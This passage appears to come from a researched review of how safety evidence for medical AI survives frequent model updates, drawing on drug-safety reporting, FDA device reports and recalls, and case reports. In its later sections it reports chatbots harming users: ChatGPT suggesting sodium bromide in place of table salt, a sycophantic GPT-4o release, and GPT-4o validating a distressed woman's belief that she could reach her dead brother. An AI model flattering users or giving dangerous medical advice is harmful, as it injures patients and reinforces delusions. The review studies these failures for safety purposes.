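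| Country | GPT-3.5 | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | 10.9% | 28.9% | 13.8% |
| Brazil | 6.2% | 34.6% | 29.7% |
| Nigeria | 4.6% | 30.4% | 10.0% |
| Pakistan | 22.2% | 37.1% | 23.7% |

GPT-4o and GPT-5 had similar rates that fell in between. The lower rates for GPT-5.2 are based on only 30 to 282 conversations per country.

The rise in high-risk conversations remained after the researchers adjusted for the type of question. They needed to adjust because people may have trusted newer models with harder questions, which would raise the rates without any change in safety. The rise also appeared among 240 people who had used both GPT-5 and GPT-5.1. The judge rated 19.0% of their conversations with the older model high-risk, compared with 27.8% for the newer one. However, each conversation took the score of its worst reply, so a model that keeps people talking longer has more chances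 to score badly. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella had no data on whether anyone came to harm, and they conclude only that risk did not decline as OpenAI upgraded ChatGPT.

An update can also make a model safer in one respect and less safe in another. In *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, Keeman and Keeman (2026) ran three OpenAI models through 14 scripted conversations about emotional distress, five times each, and had an automated judge score the 2,100 replies out of 10. From GPT-4o to the later GPT-5-mini, the average score for recognising a crisis rose from 8.41 to 9.20, while the average for avoiding unsafe advice fell from 9.70 to 9.28. Some scenarios showed much larger differences. When a minor began to disclose self-harm, GPT-4o scored 3.6 for recognising the crisis and GPT-5-mini never scored below 7.8. In a conversation about panic attacks, the score for avoiding unsafe advice fell from 9.68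 to 7.64. The overall score barely changed, so a hospital that checked only that score would have missed both the improvement and the decline.

Warnings have largely disappeared too. *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (2025) found medical disclaimers in 26.3% of answers to medical questions in 2022 and 0.97% in 2025. The decline may partly explain the worse ratings in the four-country study, where the judge also scored how well each reply protected the user.

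### Counting exposures when the version keeps changing

Suppose a hospital uses a tool 200 times a day and the vendor replaces it every 90 days. The hospital uses each version 18,000 times. If staff would have noticed any harm and saw none, the rule of three excludes only harms more common than 1 in 6,000. The 30,000 uses needed to find a 1-in-10,000 harm would take 150 days, but the vendor replaces each version after 90.

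The hospital could give its older versions some credit. Suppose each one counts half as much as the version after it. At the end of a version's 90 days, the effective exposure is:

18,000 × (1 + ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + …)

The sum in brackets approaches 2, so effective exposure approaches 36,000, and a record with no observed harms rules out harms more common than 1 in 12,000. On the day of the next update, the new version has no exposures yet and the weight of all earlier exposures halves, so effective exposure falls to about 18,000.

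More generally, if each version counts d times as much as the one after it, effective exposure approaches 18,000/(1 − d).

| Weight of each version relative to the next (d) | Effective exposures | A clean record excludes harms more common than |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18,000 | 1 in 6,000 |
| 0.5 | 36,000 | 1 in 12,000 |
| 0.9 | 180,000 | 1 in 60,000 |
| 1 | Grows by 18,000 with each version | A limit that keeps falling |

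The answer depends almost entirely on d. Nobody has measured d, so the figure of one half is an assumption. The value also varies from one failure to another. It may be close to 1 for a failure that comes from medical texts used to train every version, but it is 0 for one that came from a hidden instruction the vendor has since rewritten.

Past use of earlier versions provides no evidence about a failure that the update introduced. Suppose the new version harms 1 in 1,000 of the people it is used on. It will harm someone every five days on average, even though the hospital's clean record seems to rule out a harm rate above 1 in 12,000. The chance of at least one case reaches 95% after 15 days. If the new harm affects 1 in 10,000, there is about a one-in-six chance that no case occurs during the version's 90 days in use.

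### Does every update reset knowledge to zero?

The evidence suggests that some of what doctors had learned still applies after an update, so d, the amount that carries over, is not always 0. GPT-4 gave the same answer to nearly 88% of the licensing questions in March and June 2023. *Promise and pitfalls of AI chatbots in complex decision-making for thyroid nodules* compared answers from April 2024 and March 2025 in 12 clinical scenarios. ChatGPT's answer stayed the same in eight, Copilot's in seven and Gemini's in five, so d may also differ between vendors.

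Some failures recur across companies. Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*, gave 14 models the updated text of clinical guidelines and asked for recommendations. All 14 identified the change in guidance more often than they fully applied it. The gap was 20.1 percentage points in the strongest model. A hospital that has seen this failure in one product has good reason to look for it in the next.

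After a model update, knowledge of a past failure remains more useful than a record without failures. Anyone who knows about ChatGPT's bromide advice can put the same question to the new version in a minute, which is how regression tests work. The harms that 18,000 uneventful exposures seemed to rule out can't be rechecked as quickly, because nobody knows which questions to ask.

Medicine already has products that change under the same name. Biological drugs are proteins or other large molecules from living cells, and a new factory or a different nutrient broth can alter them slightly. Regulators in the US, Europe and Japan follow a 2004 international guideline, ICH Q5E, under which the manufacturer first compares the structure, purity, biological activity and stability of the old and new product in the laboratory. The old clinical evidence still applies if the two are highly similar, though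 not necessarily identical, and existing knowledge is good enough to predict that the remaining differences won't affect patients. If the laboratory results leave doubt, the manufacturer has to run studies in animals or people.

A modest clinical study of a changed drug can miss a rare harm. In 1998 the manufacturer of Eprex, a drug for anaemia, replaced one stabilising ingredient with another. Over the next few years, an unusual number of patients developed antibodies that shut down their production of red blood cells. Doctors and regulators had counted 175 cases by 2004. The exact cause is still in dispute. Even at its peak, the reaction affected only about 2 in 10,000 patients a year, too few for such a study to find.

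The influenza vaccine changes more openly. The World Health Organization recommends virus strains for each season, and manufacturers make the vaccine using a process that regulators have already approved. The FDA doesn't require a new trial of whether the vaccine prevents influenza. European regulators used to require small yearly trials, but dropped them in the mid-2010s in favour of closer safety monitoring at the start of each season. Regulators assume that safety mostly carries over from one year to the next, but they don't assume this of effectiveness, which researchers estimate again each season. The assumption about safety failed in Australia in 2010, when one company's vaccine caused fever convulsions in several of every thousand young children who received it. Health officials suspended the vaccine for children under five within weeks. The company later traced the problem to how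 the new strains had reacted to its usual production process.

In both cases the regulator knows what changed, and the manufacturer can measure the product before anyone receives it. A hospital using a commercial language model often does not know what changed and cannot test the new version before receiving it. Even comparing the old and new weights would reveal little about how patients will fare, and OpenAI's experience with GPT-4o shows that changes that look harmless individually can do damage together.

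*From plausible menus to trustworthy nutrition*, a paper on AI dietary advice, proposes a rule similar to the one for biological drugs. Developers may repeat only some of their tests if a change is isolated and can't alter clinical decisions. If they change the model, its instructions, its sources or its safety rules, they should repeat every stage of testing that the change affects. Most of the updates in this section would require this second kind of retesting.

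### Keeping one version longer

Hospitals and vendors can slow the turnover by *pinning* a version, or staying on one dated model until they choose to move. Once a model is generally available, Microsoft keeps its weights fixed and normally retires it 18 months after launch, with no extensions. Customers can choose to update when a new default appears, only at retirement, or never, in which case the tool stops working on the retirement date. OpenAI gives at least six months' notice before retiring its main models, three months for specialised variants and sometimes only two weeks for previews. It will shut down the August 2025 version of GPT-5 on 11 December 2026, after 16 months.

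At 200 uses a day, a version that lasts 18 months gathers about 110,000 exposures. If no harm were recorded in that time, the hospital could rule out harms more common than about 1 in 37,000, compared with 1 in 6,000 for a version that lasts 90 days. These figures hold only if the hospital also keeps the instructions, documents and safeguards unchanged.

A pinned version, however, keeps its known faults and misses later repairs. A mental-health service that pinned GPT-4o would have kept using a model that was slow to recognise a child's self-harm, even after a better one was available. A pinned model's medical knowledge also becomes outdated as guidelines change. A hospital can supply the new guidelines as documents, but Zeng and colleagues found that a model may not fully apply them.

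Pinning a model version also combines several small updates into one large one. When Microsoft retired two 2024 versions of GPT-4o on 31 March 2026, it moved customers on its standard service to GPT-5.1, which had the highest share of high-risk conversations among the main models in Roy Chowdhury and Garimella's study. Customers can usually test a replacement for about 90 days before the switch. If it turns out worse for some patients, going back to the old version may not fully solve the problem, even while that version is still available. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* found that reversing a successful upgrade can make more correct answers wrong than the upgrade did. Sheng and Lu suggest keeping both versions and sending a question to the old one when the new one seems likely to get it wrong, but their method needs access to the model's internal calculations,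 which closed commercial models do not expose.

A hospital that runs a downloadable model on its own servers can keep it indefinitely, but has to find and fix any faults itself. With a commercial model, the vendor decides when to withdraw a version. A doctor who later suspects that a withdrawn version harmed a patient can't test it again with the same question, so Patil and colleagues advise keeping the model where possible, or at least a record of its inputs and outputs.

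## Case reports and drug-safety reporting

A doctor who suspects that a treatment has harmed a patient is usually relying on a single case. Drug regulators have collected reports of such suspicions since the 1960s and searched them for patterns. Most medicines withdrawn from the market because of their harms were withdrawn on this kind of evidence.

### Thalidomide and the Yellow Card

Thalidomide went on sale in West Germany in the late 1950s as a sedative and reached Britain in April 1958. Its manufacturer also promoted it for morning sickness. German doctors reported the first babies with malformed limbs in 1959, but the manufacturer denied that the drug was responsible. TSO's *Report of an Independent Review of Access to the Yellow Card Scheme* (2004) puts the number of babies harmed at about 10,000 worldwide, including over 500 in the UK.

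Widukind Lenz, a paediatrician in Hamburg, began to suspect that thalidomide caused birth defects because the mother of one affected baby had felt tingling and weakness in her hands and feet while taking it. According to Sydney University Press, he found that 41 of 46 mothers of affected babies had taken the drug early in pregnancy, and presented the result on 18 November 1961. The drug came off the market in Germany nine days later and in Britain on 2 December.

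On 16 December 1961, *The Lancet* published a short letter from William McBride, an obstetrician in Sydney. He had seen multiple severe malformations in almost 20% of the babies whose mothers had taken thalidomide, compared with a usual rate of about 1.5% for malformations of any kind. He didn't say how many births he had seen, and he asked whether readers had seen the same thing. Lenz (1962), in *Thalidomide and Congenital Abnormalities*, replied that he had seen 52 malformed infants whose mothers had taken the drug.

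At McBride's rates, a doctor who delivered 50 babies exposed to thalidomide would see ten with malformations, when fewer than one would normally be expected. The James Lind Library's *Thalidomide an unanticipated adverse effect* attributes the discovery to how striking and unusual the defect was. It adds that patients sometimes make the connection first. The mother of a young woman with vaginal cancer suggested that diethylstilbestrol might be the cause.

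Britain had no formal system for monitoring the safety of medicines before thalidomide. On 4 May 1964 Sir Derrick Dunlop, who chaired the new Committee on Safety of Drugs, wrote to every doctor in the country, asking them to report promptly "any untoward condition in a patient which might be the result of drug treatment". They could use reply-paid yellow cards, and the scheme became known as the Yellow Card. A *spontaneous report* of this kind is voluntary and needs no proof that the drug caused the harm. Dunlop promised confidentiality, and ministers pledged never to use the reports to discipline doctors or question the cost of their prescriptions.

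The cards covered old drugs as well as new ones, which mattered because the licensing law that took effect in 1971 applied only to new drugs. Officials did not finish reviewing the old ones until 1990, according to *A historical argument for regulatory failure in the case of Primodos*. By 2014 the scheme had received over 750,000 reports, and about 7% of new ones came directly from patients, who had been able to report since 2005, as MHRA's *Yellow Card Scheme looks to the future at 50th anniversary forum* records. (The MHRA is the British regulator.)

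TSO lists 14 major safety problems that the cards helped identify between 1995 and 2003, including seizures with the smoking-cessation drug bupropion and torn tendons with quinolone antibiotics. In ten cases the product stayed on sale with new warnings or restrictions. The other four products came off the British market, though one, the antipsychotic sertindole, returned in 2002 with stronger warnings.

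### From one patient to a warning label

A single good case report can lead the FDA to change a drug's label. In May 2023 the FDA approved Veozah (fezolinetant), a tablet for menopausal hot flashes. The FDA (2024) describes a patient whose liver tests were normal before she started it. Within 40 days she had jaundice, itching, nausea and dark urine. One liver enzyme was more than ten times its normal level, and bilirubin, the pigment that causes jaundice, was more than three times its normal level. Her prescriber looked for other causes with an ultrasound and tests for viral hepatitis, and found none. After she stopped taking the drug, her symptoms faded and her blood tests returned to normal.

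The case went into the FDA Adverse Event Reporting System (FAERS), the American counterpart of the Yellow Card database. FDA staff reviewed it and concluded that Veozah had caused the injury. On 12 September 2024 the FDA added a warning about liver injury to the label and told doctors to test patients' blood more often in the first months of treatment. In December it made the warning a boxed warning.

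The first warning came 16 months after approval, much sooner than the 4.2 years that Downing and colleagues found typical for a drug's first safety event. The label already warned of abnormal liver tests and required doctors to check for them, so this patient had a normal pre-treatment result for comparison. About 28,700 Americans received the drug in May 2024, but the FDA said it could not determine how likely the injury was.

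### Judging a single case

By 1981 doctors were sorting suspected drug reactions into "definite", "probable", "possible" and "doubtful", but different assessors often put the same case in different categories. Naranjo and his colleagues (1981) therefore devised ten questions with fixed points for each answer. The first seven questions below follow the *Naranjo Adverse Drug Reaction Probability Scale*. An unknown answer scores zero. The last column applies the questions to the Veozah patient.

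| Question | Yes | No | Veozah patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are there earlier conclusive reports of this reaction? | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| Did the event follow the drug? | +2 | −1 | +2 |
| Did it improve when the patient stopped the drug or took an antidote? | +1 | 0 | +1 |
| Did it return when the patient restarted the drug? | +2 | −1 | 0 (unknown) |
| Could something else have caused it? | −1 | +2 | +2 |
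| Did it return with a placebo? | −1 | +1 | 0 (unknown) |
| Did tests find a toxic level of the drug in the body? | +1 | 0 | 0 (unknown) |
| Did it vary with the dose? | +1 | 0 | 0 (unknown) |
| Had the patient reacted to a similar drug before? | +1 | 0 | 0 (unknown) |
| Did objective evidence confirm the event? | +1 | 0 | +1 |

The total is 6. According to Medical Algorithms' *Adverse drug reaction probability scale*, 9 or more points make a reaction definite, 5 to 8 probable, 1 to 4 possible, and 0 or fewer doubtful. Even if the patient had restarted Veozah and fallen ill again, the score would have been 8, which is still only probable. Doctors seldom run that test because it could destroy the patient's liver.

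Most reports contain much less. In *Optimizing Large Language Models for Causality Assessment in Pharmacovigilance*, Heckmann, Vermillet and colleagues (2026) had four people apply the scale to 723 FAERS reports. The assessors gave no points for timing in 99% of the reports, because those reports lacked treatment dates. None of the reports had usable information about blood levels, the effect of changing the dose, or earlier reactions. The average score was 2.5, which means "possible".

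Without a structured method, experts may hardly agree. Heckmann and colleagues cite a 2007 study in which five senior drug-safety specialists judged 31 suspected reactions. Their agreement was 0.05, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. Medical Algorithms gives 0.69 to 0.86 for pairs of assessors using the ten questions. The cases were different, so the gap is not an exact measure of how much the questions help.

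The question about recurrence is much easier to answer for a chatbot than for a drug, because a doctor can enter the same prompt again without harming anyone. Clinicians did this when they asked ChatGPT what could replace table salt, and it again suggested bromide. The test is valid only if the chatbot's version has not changed. Recovery on stopping is less useful as evidence about a chatbot, because bromide poisoning fades once the patient stops taking bromide, wherever the idea of taking it came from.

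### Searching the database

Analysts can't read every report closely, so they first look for drugs with an unusually large share of reports about one kind of harm. A common measure is the *proportional reporting ratio*. Suppose 20 of a database's 400 reports about one drug describe liver injury, compared with 500 of its 100,000 reports about all other drugs. The shares are 5% and 0.5%, so the ratio is 10.

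| | Liver injury reports | All reports | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| This drug | 20 | 400 | 5% |
| All other drugs | 500 | 100,000 | 0.5% |

The ratio is 5% divided by 0.5%, or 10. If this drug's reports resembled the rest, only 2 of the 400 would describe liver injury.

A high ratio can also come from very few reports. A drug with ten reports, one of them about liver injury, has a ratio of 20. Analysts therefore often require at least three cases, a ratio of at least 2, and a statistical test result that would be unlikely by chance.

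The 5% in the table is a share of liver injury reports among all reports for the drug, not a share of the drug's users. Twenty cases would be 1 in 500 if 10,000 people had taken the drug and 1 in 50,000 if a million had, but the ratio would be 10 either way. The true number of injuries would probably be higher than 20, and some of the 20 might have another cause. A ratio of 10 is therefore a signal, a reason to review the 20 reports one by one and then perhaps to compare users with non-users in medical records.

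Unlike a simple count, the ratio can stay accurate even when most harms go unreported. If doctors report a tenth of all harms from this drug but only a fiftieth of harms from others, each drug's liver-injury reports and total reports fall by the same factor, so the two shares stay the same. This no longer holds when people become more likely to report one particular harm from one particular drug.

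### Missing reports and sudden floods

A 2006 review by Lorna Hazell and Saad Shakir found that a median of 94% of adverse drug reactions went unreported. *Awareness and compliance with pharmacovigilance requirements amongst UK oncology healthcare professionals* gives British estimates that about 10% of serious reactions and 2% to 4% of others are reported. If 10% of serious reactions are reported, about 30 people must have one before there is a 95% chance that at least one case has been reported.

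Doctors sometimes forget to report, or hold back because they are unsure that the drug caused the harm, though they have only ever needed a suspicion to file a Yellow Card. Requiring reports by law does not seem to help. TSO notes that such laws had not raised reporting by health professionals in other countries, and recommends against one for Britain. Making reporting easier has worked better. In 1997 the British regulator gave HIV specialists a form that left out details identifying the patient. The regulator received 207 reports in the next seven months, compared with 112 in the seven months before.

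Such efforts also make the numbers harder to interpret. British reports rose in the mid-1970s after the withdrawal of practolol, a heart drug that damaged patients' eyes and skin, and again in 1986, when prescription pads began to include a Yellow Card. They also rose in 2000 during a campaign to vaccinate everyone under 18 against meningitis C, when more doses were being given and side effects were getting more attention. *Pharmacogenetics and adverse drug reports* attributes part of the long-term growth in Yellow Cards to greater awareness.

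Publicity can create a false signal or hide a real one, even when the drug's danger hasn't changed. If a newspaper story about liver injury prompts doctors to report 20 old cases, liver injuries go from 20 of the 400 reports for the drug in the table to 40 of 420, and the drug's ratio rises from 10 to 19. If the story is instead about a harmless rash and prompts 1,600 reports of rashes, liver injuries become 20 of 2,000 reports and the ratio falls to 2.

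Researchers often don't find out whether a suspected drug reaction was real. *Delays in the post-marketing withdrawal of drugs* (Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson, 2015) cites a follow-up of 63 suspected reactions that doctors had described in five medical journals in 1997. Nobody had published any further detailed evaluation of 52 of them, and controlled studies supported the suspicion in only three. The other 60 may still have been real, but doctors are left with many possible harms that nobody has confirmed or ruled out.

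### What language models add

FAERS received more than two million reports in 2025, up from 781,619 in 2011. Language models could help staff sort them and find unreported harms in medical records. *Large Language Models in Adverse Drug Reaction Detection and Pharmacovigilance* (Kim, Oh and Jeong, 2026) reviews 83 studies of such uses. In 26 of them, the largest group, models read clinical notes and other hospital records.

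Models do best at narrow tasks with a clear right answer. In one study, researchers told GPT-4 to find mentions of adverse reactions in text and to check and correct its own work. It achieved an F1 score of 0.921 out of 1, a measure that combines the share of real mentions it found with the share of its finds that were correct. In another study, GPT-4 translated plain-English questions into database queries. Giving it a document that explained the context raised the share of correct queries from 8.3% to 78.3%.

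A third study used smaller, downloadable models to search hospital records for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs, that developed during the stay. The models found 87.5% to 100% of the cases and correctly cleared 94.9% to 98.9% of the other patients. Those are good results for a common complication. If 1 patient in 100 had a clot, 10,000 records would yield about 90 to 100 real cases and 109 to 505 false alarms, which staff could check. For a harm that affects 1 patient in 10,000, the same accuracy would yield one real case and 110 to 510 false alarms.

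Models do worse at deciding whether a drug caused the harm. Heckmann and colleagues used GPT-5.2, the model behind ChatGPT for Healthcare at its launch, to answer the Naranjo questions for the same FAERS reports. In a sample of 100, its category matched the human assessors' 45% of the time. Its answers often placed the harm after the drug when the report had no dates, and it rated 31 reactions "probable" where the assessors rated none that high.

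The researchers raised agreement to 72% by adjusting the randomness of the model's output for each report. But they chose the settings by comparing the model's answers with the assessors', which is impossible for a new report that nobody has assessed. Three of the four assessors were master's students, so the model was not always wrong when it disagreed with them. Newer models may reason better, but they can't recover a date that the reporter left out. A model that reads the full medical record could recover it, because prescriptions and blood tests are dated.

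Kim and colleagues found few tests in live use. One of their two reviewers judged the evaluation design to be at high risk of bias in 70% of the studies, and the other in 76%. Still, the potential gain from reading records is large. If a hospital system recognised and passed on half of all cases instead of 6%, a first report would be 95% likely after about five people had been harmed, instead of 50.

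### From the first report to action

Reporting a harm earlier protects patients only if someone acts on the report. In *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions*, Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson (2016) looked up the launch date, the first published report of the harm, and the first country to withdraw the drug for medicines first withdrawn between 1953 and 2013. Liver damage was the most common reason for withdrawal, at 18%, and deaths were part of the reason in a quarter of cases.

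For 330 of the 462 medicines, or 71%, the best evidence at the time came from case reports or similarly weak studies. For 27 it came from randomised trials, and for six from systematic reviews. The share relying on case reports fell from 85% for drugs launched in the 1950s to 64% for those launched in the 1990s and 35% for those launched between 2000 and 2008, though this last group contained only 26 drugs.

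| Median time | All 462 medicines | Launched after 1960 |
|---|---|---|
| Launch to first report of the harm | 8 years | 4 years |
| First report to first withdrawal | 6 years | 3 years |
| Launch to first withdrawal | 18 years | 10 years |

The first two rows don't add up to the third because medians of separate intervals don't have to. The intervals also varied widely. For a quarter of the drugs launched after 1960, the first withdrawal came at least eight years after the first report.

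Harms have been reported sooner after launch for newer drugs, so withdrawals have also come sooner after launch. But among drugs launched after 1960, the time from first report to withdrawal did not consistently shorten, and drugs whose harms were reported quickly were not withdrawn any faster after the report. Deaths did not reliably speed up withdrawal either. In their 2015 study of drugs withdrawn because of deaths, Onakpoya and colleagues found that 38 of the 81 launched after 1950 were not withdrawn anywhere until more than two years after the first reported death.

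The researchers stopped searching in 2014, which should have made recent delays look shorter than they were. A drug launched in 2005 could appear only if some country withdrew it within about nine years, so slower withdrawals are missing. The study still found no consistent improvement, and this bias makes that finding more convincing. However, over 80% of withdrawals from 1985 onwards came within five years of the first report, compared with just over half across the whole period, which suggests some improvement.

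Some of the delay was probably reasonable. The first report of a real harm stands out only in hindsight, because it arrives among many reports that come to nothing. Regulators who withdraw a drug too readily deprive patients of a treatment that works. Regulators can also disagree about the same evidence. Doctors reported the first death from the painkiller metamizole in 1952. Norway and Sweden withdrew it in 1974, Sweden brought it back in 1995 and withdrew it again in 1999, and other countries kept it on sale with a changed label. Of the 462 medicines, 179 left the market in only one country and 43 left it worldwide. African countries withdrew far fewer than European ones.

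Faster detection alone would therefore shorten only part of the delay. Suppose a drug follows the post-1960 medians, with four years to the first report and three more to withdrawal. If a language model reading hospital records found the harm after one year, patients would be spared three years of exposure, but the drug would still stay on sale for three years after that. If the model also flagged many more suspected harms and the regulator had no extra staff to investigate them, the time from report to withdrawal could grow.

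If a vendor updates an AI tool every 90 days, three years spans about 12 versions. By the time anyone acted on a report, the version that caused the harm would be gone, and nobody might know whether later versions had the same fault. Onakpoya and colleagues recommend agreed rules for when to withdraw a drug, and temporary suspension while researchers investigate. Both ideas suit AI tools well. OpenAI began restoring the previous GPT-4o four days after it started to release the sycophantic one, because it could see the problem, had the power to act, and still had the old version. Patients who lose a drug may have no substitute, but chatbot users can often go back to an earlier version, so a vendor can justify suspending an update on weaker evidence than a regulator would need to withdraw a drug.

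## Reports of harm from medical AI and chatbots

The FDA built its reporting system for medical devices around hardware, such as stents and hip implants, but it now also receives reports about devices that use AI. No equivalent system exists for general chatbots, and most of what doctors know about the harm these chatbots do comes from a few published cases.

### What the FDA's device reports contain

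American hospitals and manufacturers must tell the FDA when a device may have contributed to a death or serious injury. Manufacturers must also report any malfunction that would likely cause a death or serious injury if it happened again. Doctors and patients can report too, but don't have to. The reports go into a public database called MAUDE, the device counterpart of FAERS.

Few of the early reports concerned errors by the AI itself. Between 2015 and October 2021, MAUDE received 266 reports about 25 devices that researchers could confirm used machine learning. One mammography machine accounted for 184 of the reports. Most reports described mechanical failures, such as an X-ray arm that moved on its own, and only 25 described an error by an algorithm. Another 18 described people using a device wrongly. Ten of those 18 involved harm to a patient, compared with 33 of the other 248, so reports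 of misuse appeared about four times as likely to involve harm. The real difference in risk may be smaller, because people have little reason to report their own mistakes when nobody is hurt.

*A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) matched 823 AI devices to 943 reports from 2010 to 2023. A laboratory machine that identifies microbes and a blood glucose meter that works with a phone app together accounted for 594 of the reports. The paper attributes over 98% of the reports to fewer than five devices, but its breakdown by product type seems to allow no more than 82%. These products are not necessarily worse than others, because their makers may report more diligently and nobody knows how often people used them.

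Of the 691 AI devices that the FDA had cleared by July 2023, only 36 had any reports in MAUDE by November 2024. The other 655 may be safe, little used or poorly monitored. The rule of three can't put an upper limit on their rate of harm, because it requires the number of exposures, which MAUDE doesn't record.

The reports that do exist often lack basic facts. All 943 in Babic and colleagues' sample omitted where the event happened, and 32% omitted the date, compared with 22% for medical devices in general. Without a date, an investigator may be unable to tell which software version was in use. The categories can also be misleading. Manufacturers had coded two of the events as deaths, but the accompanying text gave no reason to blame the device in either case. In another case, a heart-scan analysis wrongly cleared a patient who later needed an urgent procedure, an error the manufacturer traced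 to a human analyst.

### When the software is working as designed

Five people used a home heart monitor during a heart attack, and it showed a normal rhythm. One put off going to hospital. The monitor detects irregular rhythms, and a person having a heart attack can have a regular one, so it had not malfunctioned. The cases were reported to MAUDE, the FDA's database of medical device reports, but the manufacturer attributed them to user error.

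Errors are harder to detect in software that gives probabilities. Babic and colleagues imagine a tool that estimates an 80% chance that a patient has a disease, and the patient turns out to be healthy. The tool may have been right, since one in five such patients should be healthy. If it gives the same estimate for 100 patients and only 30 have the disease, it is badly wrong, but a doctor who sees only one of those patients can't tell.

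The same problem can hide a bad update. Suppose a tool reads 10,000 women's mammograms a year, 60 of the women have cancer, and the tool is known to catch 90% of cancers. It should miss about six. After an update, it misses 12. Each miss looks like one of the expected six, so no doctor has a malfunction to report. Only someone who counts the misses will notice that they have doubled.

Doctors may also find a tool useless and ignore it, and MAUDE would have no record of this. Babic and colleagues propose that manufacturers report every three months on significant changes to a device's training data or to the conditions in which people use it, and that they check whether similar patients get similar results. This would reveal problems that individual reports can't, though a tool with a new version every 90 days could change again before anyone had studied the last report.

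### Recalls

A recall means someone has judged a fault in a device serious enough to act on. The manufacturer may fix the software or issue new instructions, and the device often stays on the market. Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, searched for recalls of 950 AI devices and found 182, involving 60 of the devices. Errors of diagnosis or measurement accounted for 109 of the recalls.

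About 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly twice the rate for all devices that the FDA cleared by the same route. Lee and colleagues also estimated recall rates in a way that allows for many AI devices being too new to have had a late recall. They estimated that 3.4% of devices had a recall within one year and 8.2% within five, so the first year still accounts for about 40% of the five-year total.

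Most AI devices reach the American market because they resemble an earlier device, and the FDA does not usually require tests on patients. Lee and colleagues found that devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern among 903 devices, 43 of which had been recalled.

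| Clinical performance study | Devices | Recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 505 | 13 (2.6%) |
| No | 218 | 17 (7.8%) |
| No information | 180 | 13 (7.2%) |

The pattern weakened when Ren and colleagues adjusted for other features of the devices. Devices without information about a study had 1.39 times the recall risk of devices with it, but the plausible range ran from 0.84 to 3.52, so there may be no difference. Hardware was the clearest risk factor. Devices that combined it with software had more than four times the recall risk of software alone, perhaps because they have more parts that can fail.

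The median time from authorisation to recall was 458 days, much shorter than the 4.2 years for a new drug's first safety event, though the devices had less time for a late recall to occur. Many of these recalls may have begun without a report to regulators. Ren and colleagues searched MAUDE and the safety notices on 18 European regulators' websites, and found nothing about 22 of the 43 recalled devices. Either the search missed some reports or people found the faults in other ways, such as through the manufacturer's own testing. Manufacturers can also fix a fault in a routine update without calling it a recall, and Lee and colleagues could not count those fixes.

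### TruDi

The TruDi Navigation System shows surgeons where their instruments are inside a patient's head during sinus operations. In 2021 Acclarent, the company that sold it, announced that the system now used machine learning. *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026), a Reuters investigation reprinted by Tuoi Tre News, compares the FDA's reports from before and after the change.

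In TruDi's roughly three years on the market without AI, the FDA received seven reports of malfunctions and one of an injury. In the four years or so after AI was added, it received at least 100 reports of malfunctions and adverse events, a rise from about three a year to about 25. According to the reports, at least 10 people were injured, most of them allegedly because the system showed surgeons the wrong position for their instruments. A surgeon punctured the base of one patient's skull. Two patients had strokes after damage to a major artery, and both have sued. Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, told Reuters that there was no credible evidence linking TruDi or its AI to any injury.

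A ninefold rise in reports is a strong signal, but it can't show that the AI caused the injuries. Nobody has published the number of operations that used TruDi. If surgeons used it nine times as often after 2021, the rate of reports per operation did not change. The FDA also sometimes receives several reports about one incident. Surgeons can injure an artery or the skull base in sinus operations without any navigation system, and the company may have changed other parts of the software when it added the AI.

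To distinguish between these explanations, an investigator would need to know how many operations used each version and the recorded position of the instruments in each injured patient. The manufacturer and the hospitals are the most likely to hold these data. The same difficulty arises with 16 reports that Medtronic's implanted heart monitors had failed to recognise abnormal rhythms or pauses. Medtronic reviewed all 16 and concluded that its device had missed only one abnormal rhythm, but it declined to explain fully what had gone wrong in each case.

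Reuters found at least 1,401 reports from 2021 to October 2025 across all the devices on the FDA's AI list. At least 115 of the reports mentioned software, algorithms or programming. About 15 of the 40 AI scientists in the FDA's main unit for assessing such devices left or lost their jobs in early 2025, which reduced the number of people who could follow up the reports.

### The bromide case

The man who replaced his table salt with sodium bromide came to an emergency department convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him. *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk, 2025) describes how his doctors worked out the cause from odd blood results and advice from poison specialists. His bromide level was 1,700 mg per litre, more than 200 times the normal maximum. He hallucinated, tried to escape and spent three weeks in hospital. He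 explained only as he recovered that he had been using bromide for three months after consulting ChatGPT.

The blood test shows that bromide poisoned him, but the evidence about ChatGPT's part is much weaker. Eichenberger and colleagues did not have a record of the conversation, and could only infer from the dates that he had used ChatGPT 3.5 or 4.0. He remembered reading that bromide could replace chloride, but they thought this probably referred to another purpose, such as cleaning.

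When the doctors asked ChatGPT 3.5 themselves, the answer again included bromide, with only a note that context matters. The test shows that the model could produce such an answer, but not what the patient read, because the doctors didn't know how he had worded his question, what he had written before it, or whether he had used that version.

A retest that finds no dangerous answer would prove little, since a chatbot can answer the same question differently each time. If a model gives a dangerous answer on 5% of attempts, one retest will usually miss it. By the rule of three, a tester needs about 60 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

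### Delusions linked to chatbots

Psychiatrists have more direct evidence about a different harm, delusions, because some patients kept their conversations with chatbots. Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues (2025), in *You're Not Crazy*, describe Ms A, a 26-year-old medical professional with no history of psychosis. She took a stimulant for attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder and had recently gone 36 hours without sleep. She asked GPT-4o to help her find a digital version of her brother, who had died three years earlier. It warned her that it could not replace him, but also told her that tools for "digital resurrection" were emerging and that she was not crazy. Hours later she was in a psychiatric hospital, believing she could communicate with him.

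Ms A recovered on an antipsychotic. After she went home, her psychiatrist stopped that drug and restarted the stimulant. She also resumed using ChatGPT, which by then ran on GPT-5. Three months later, after losing sleep while travelling, she became deluded about her brother again.

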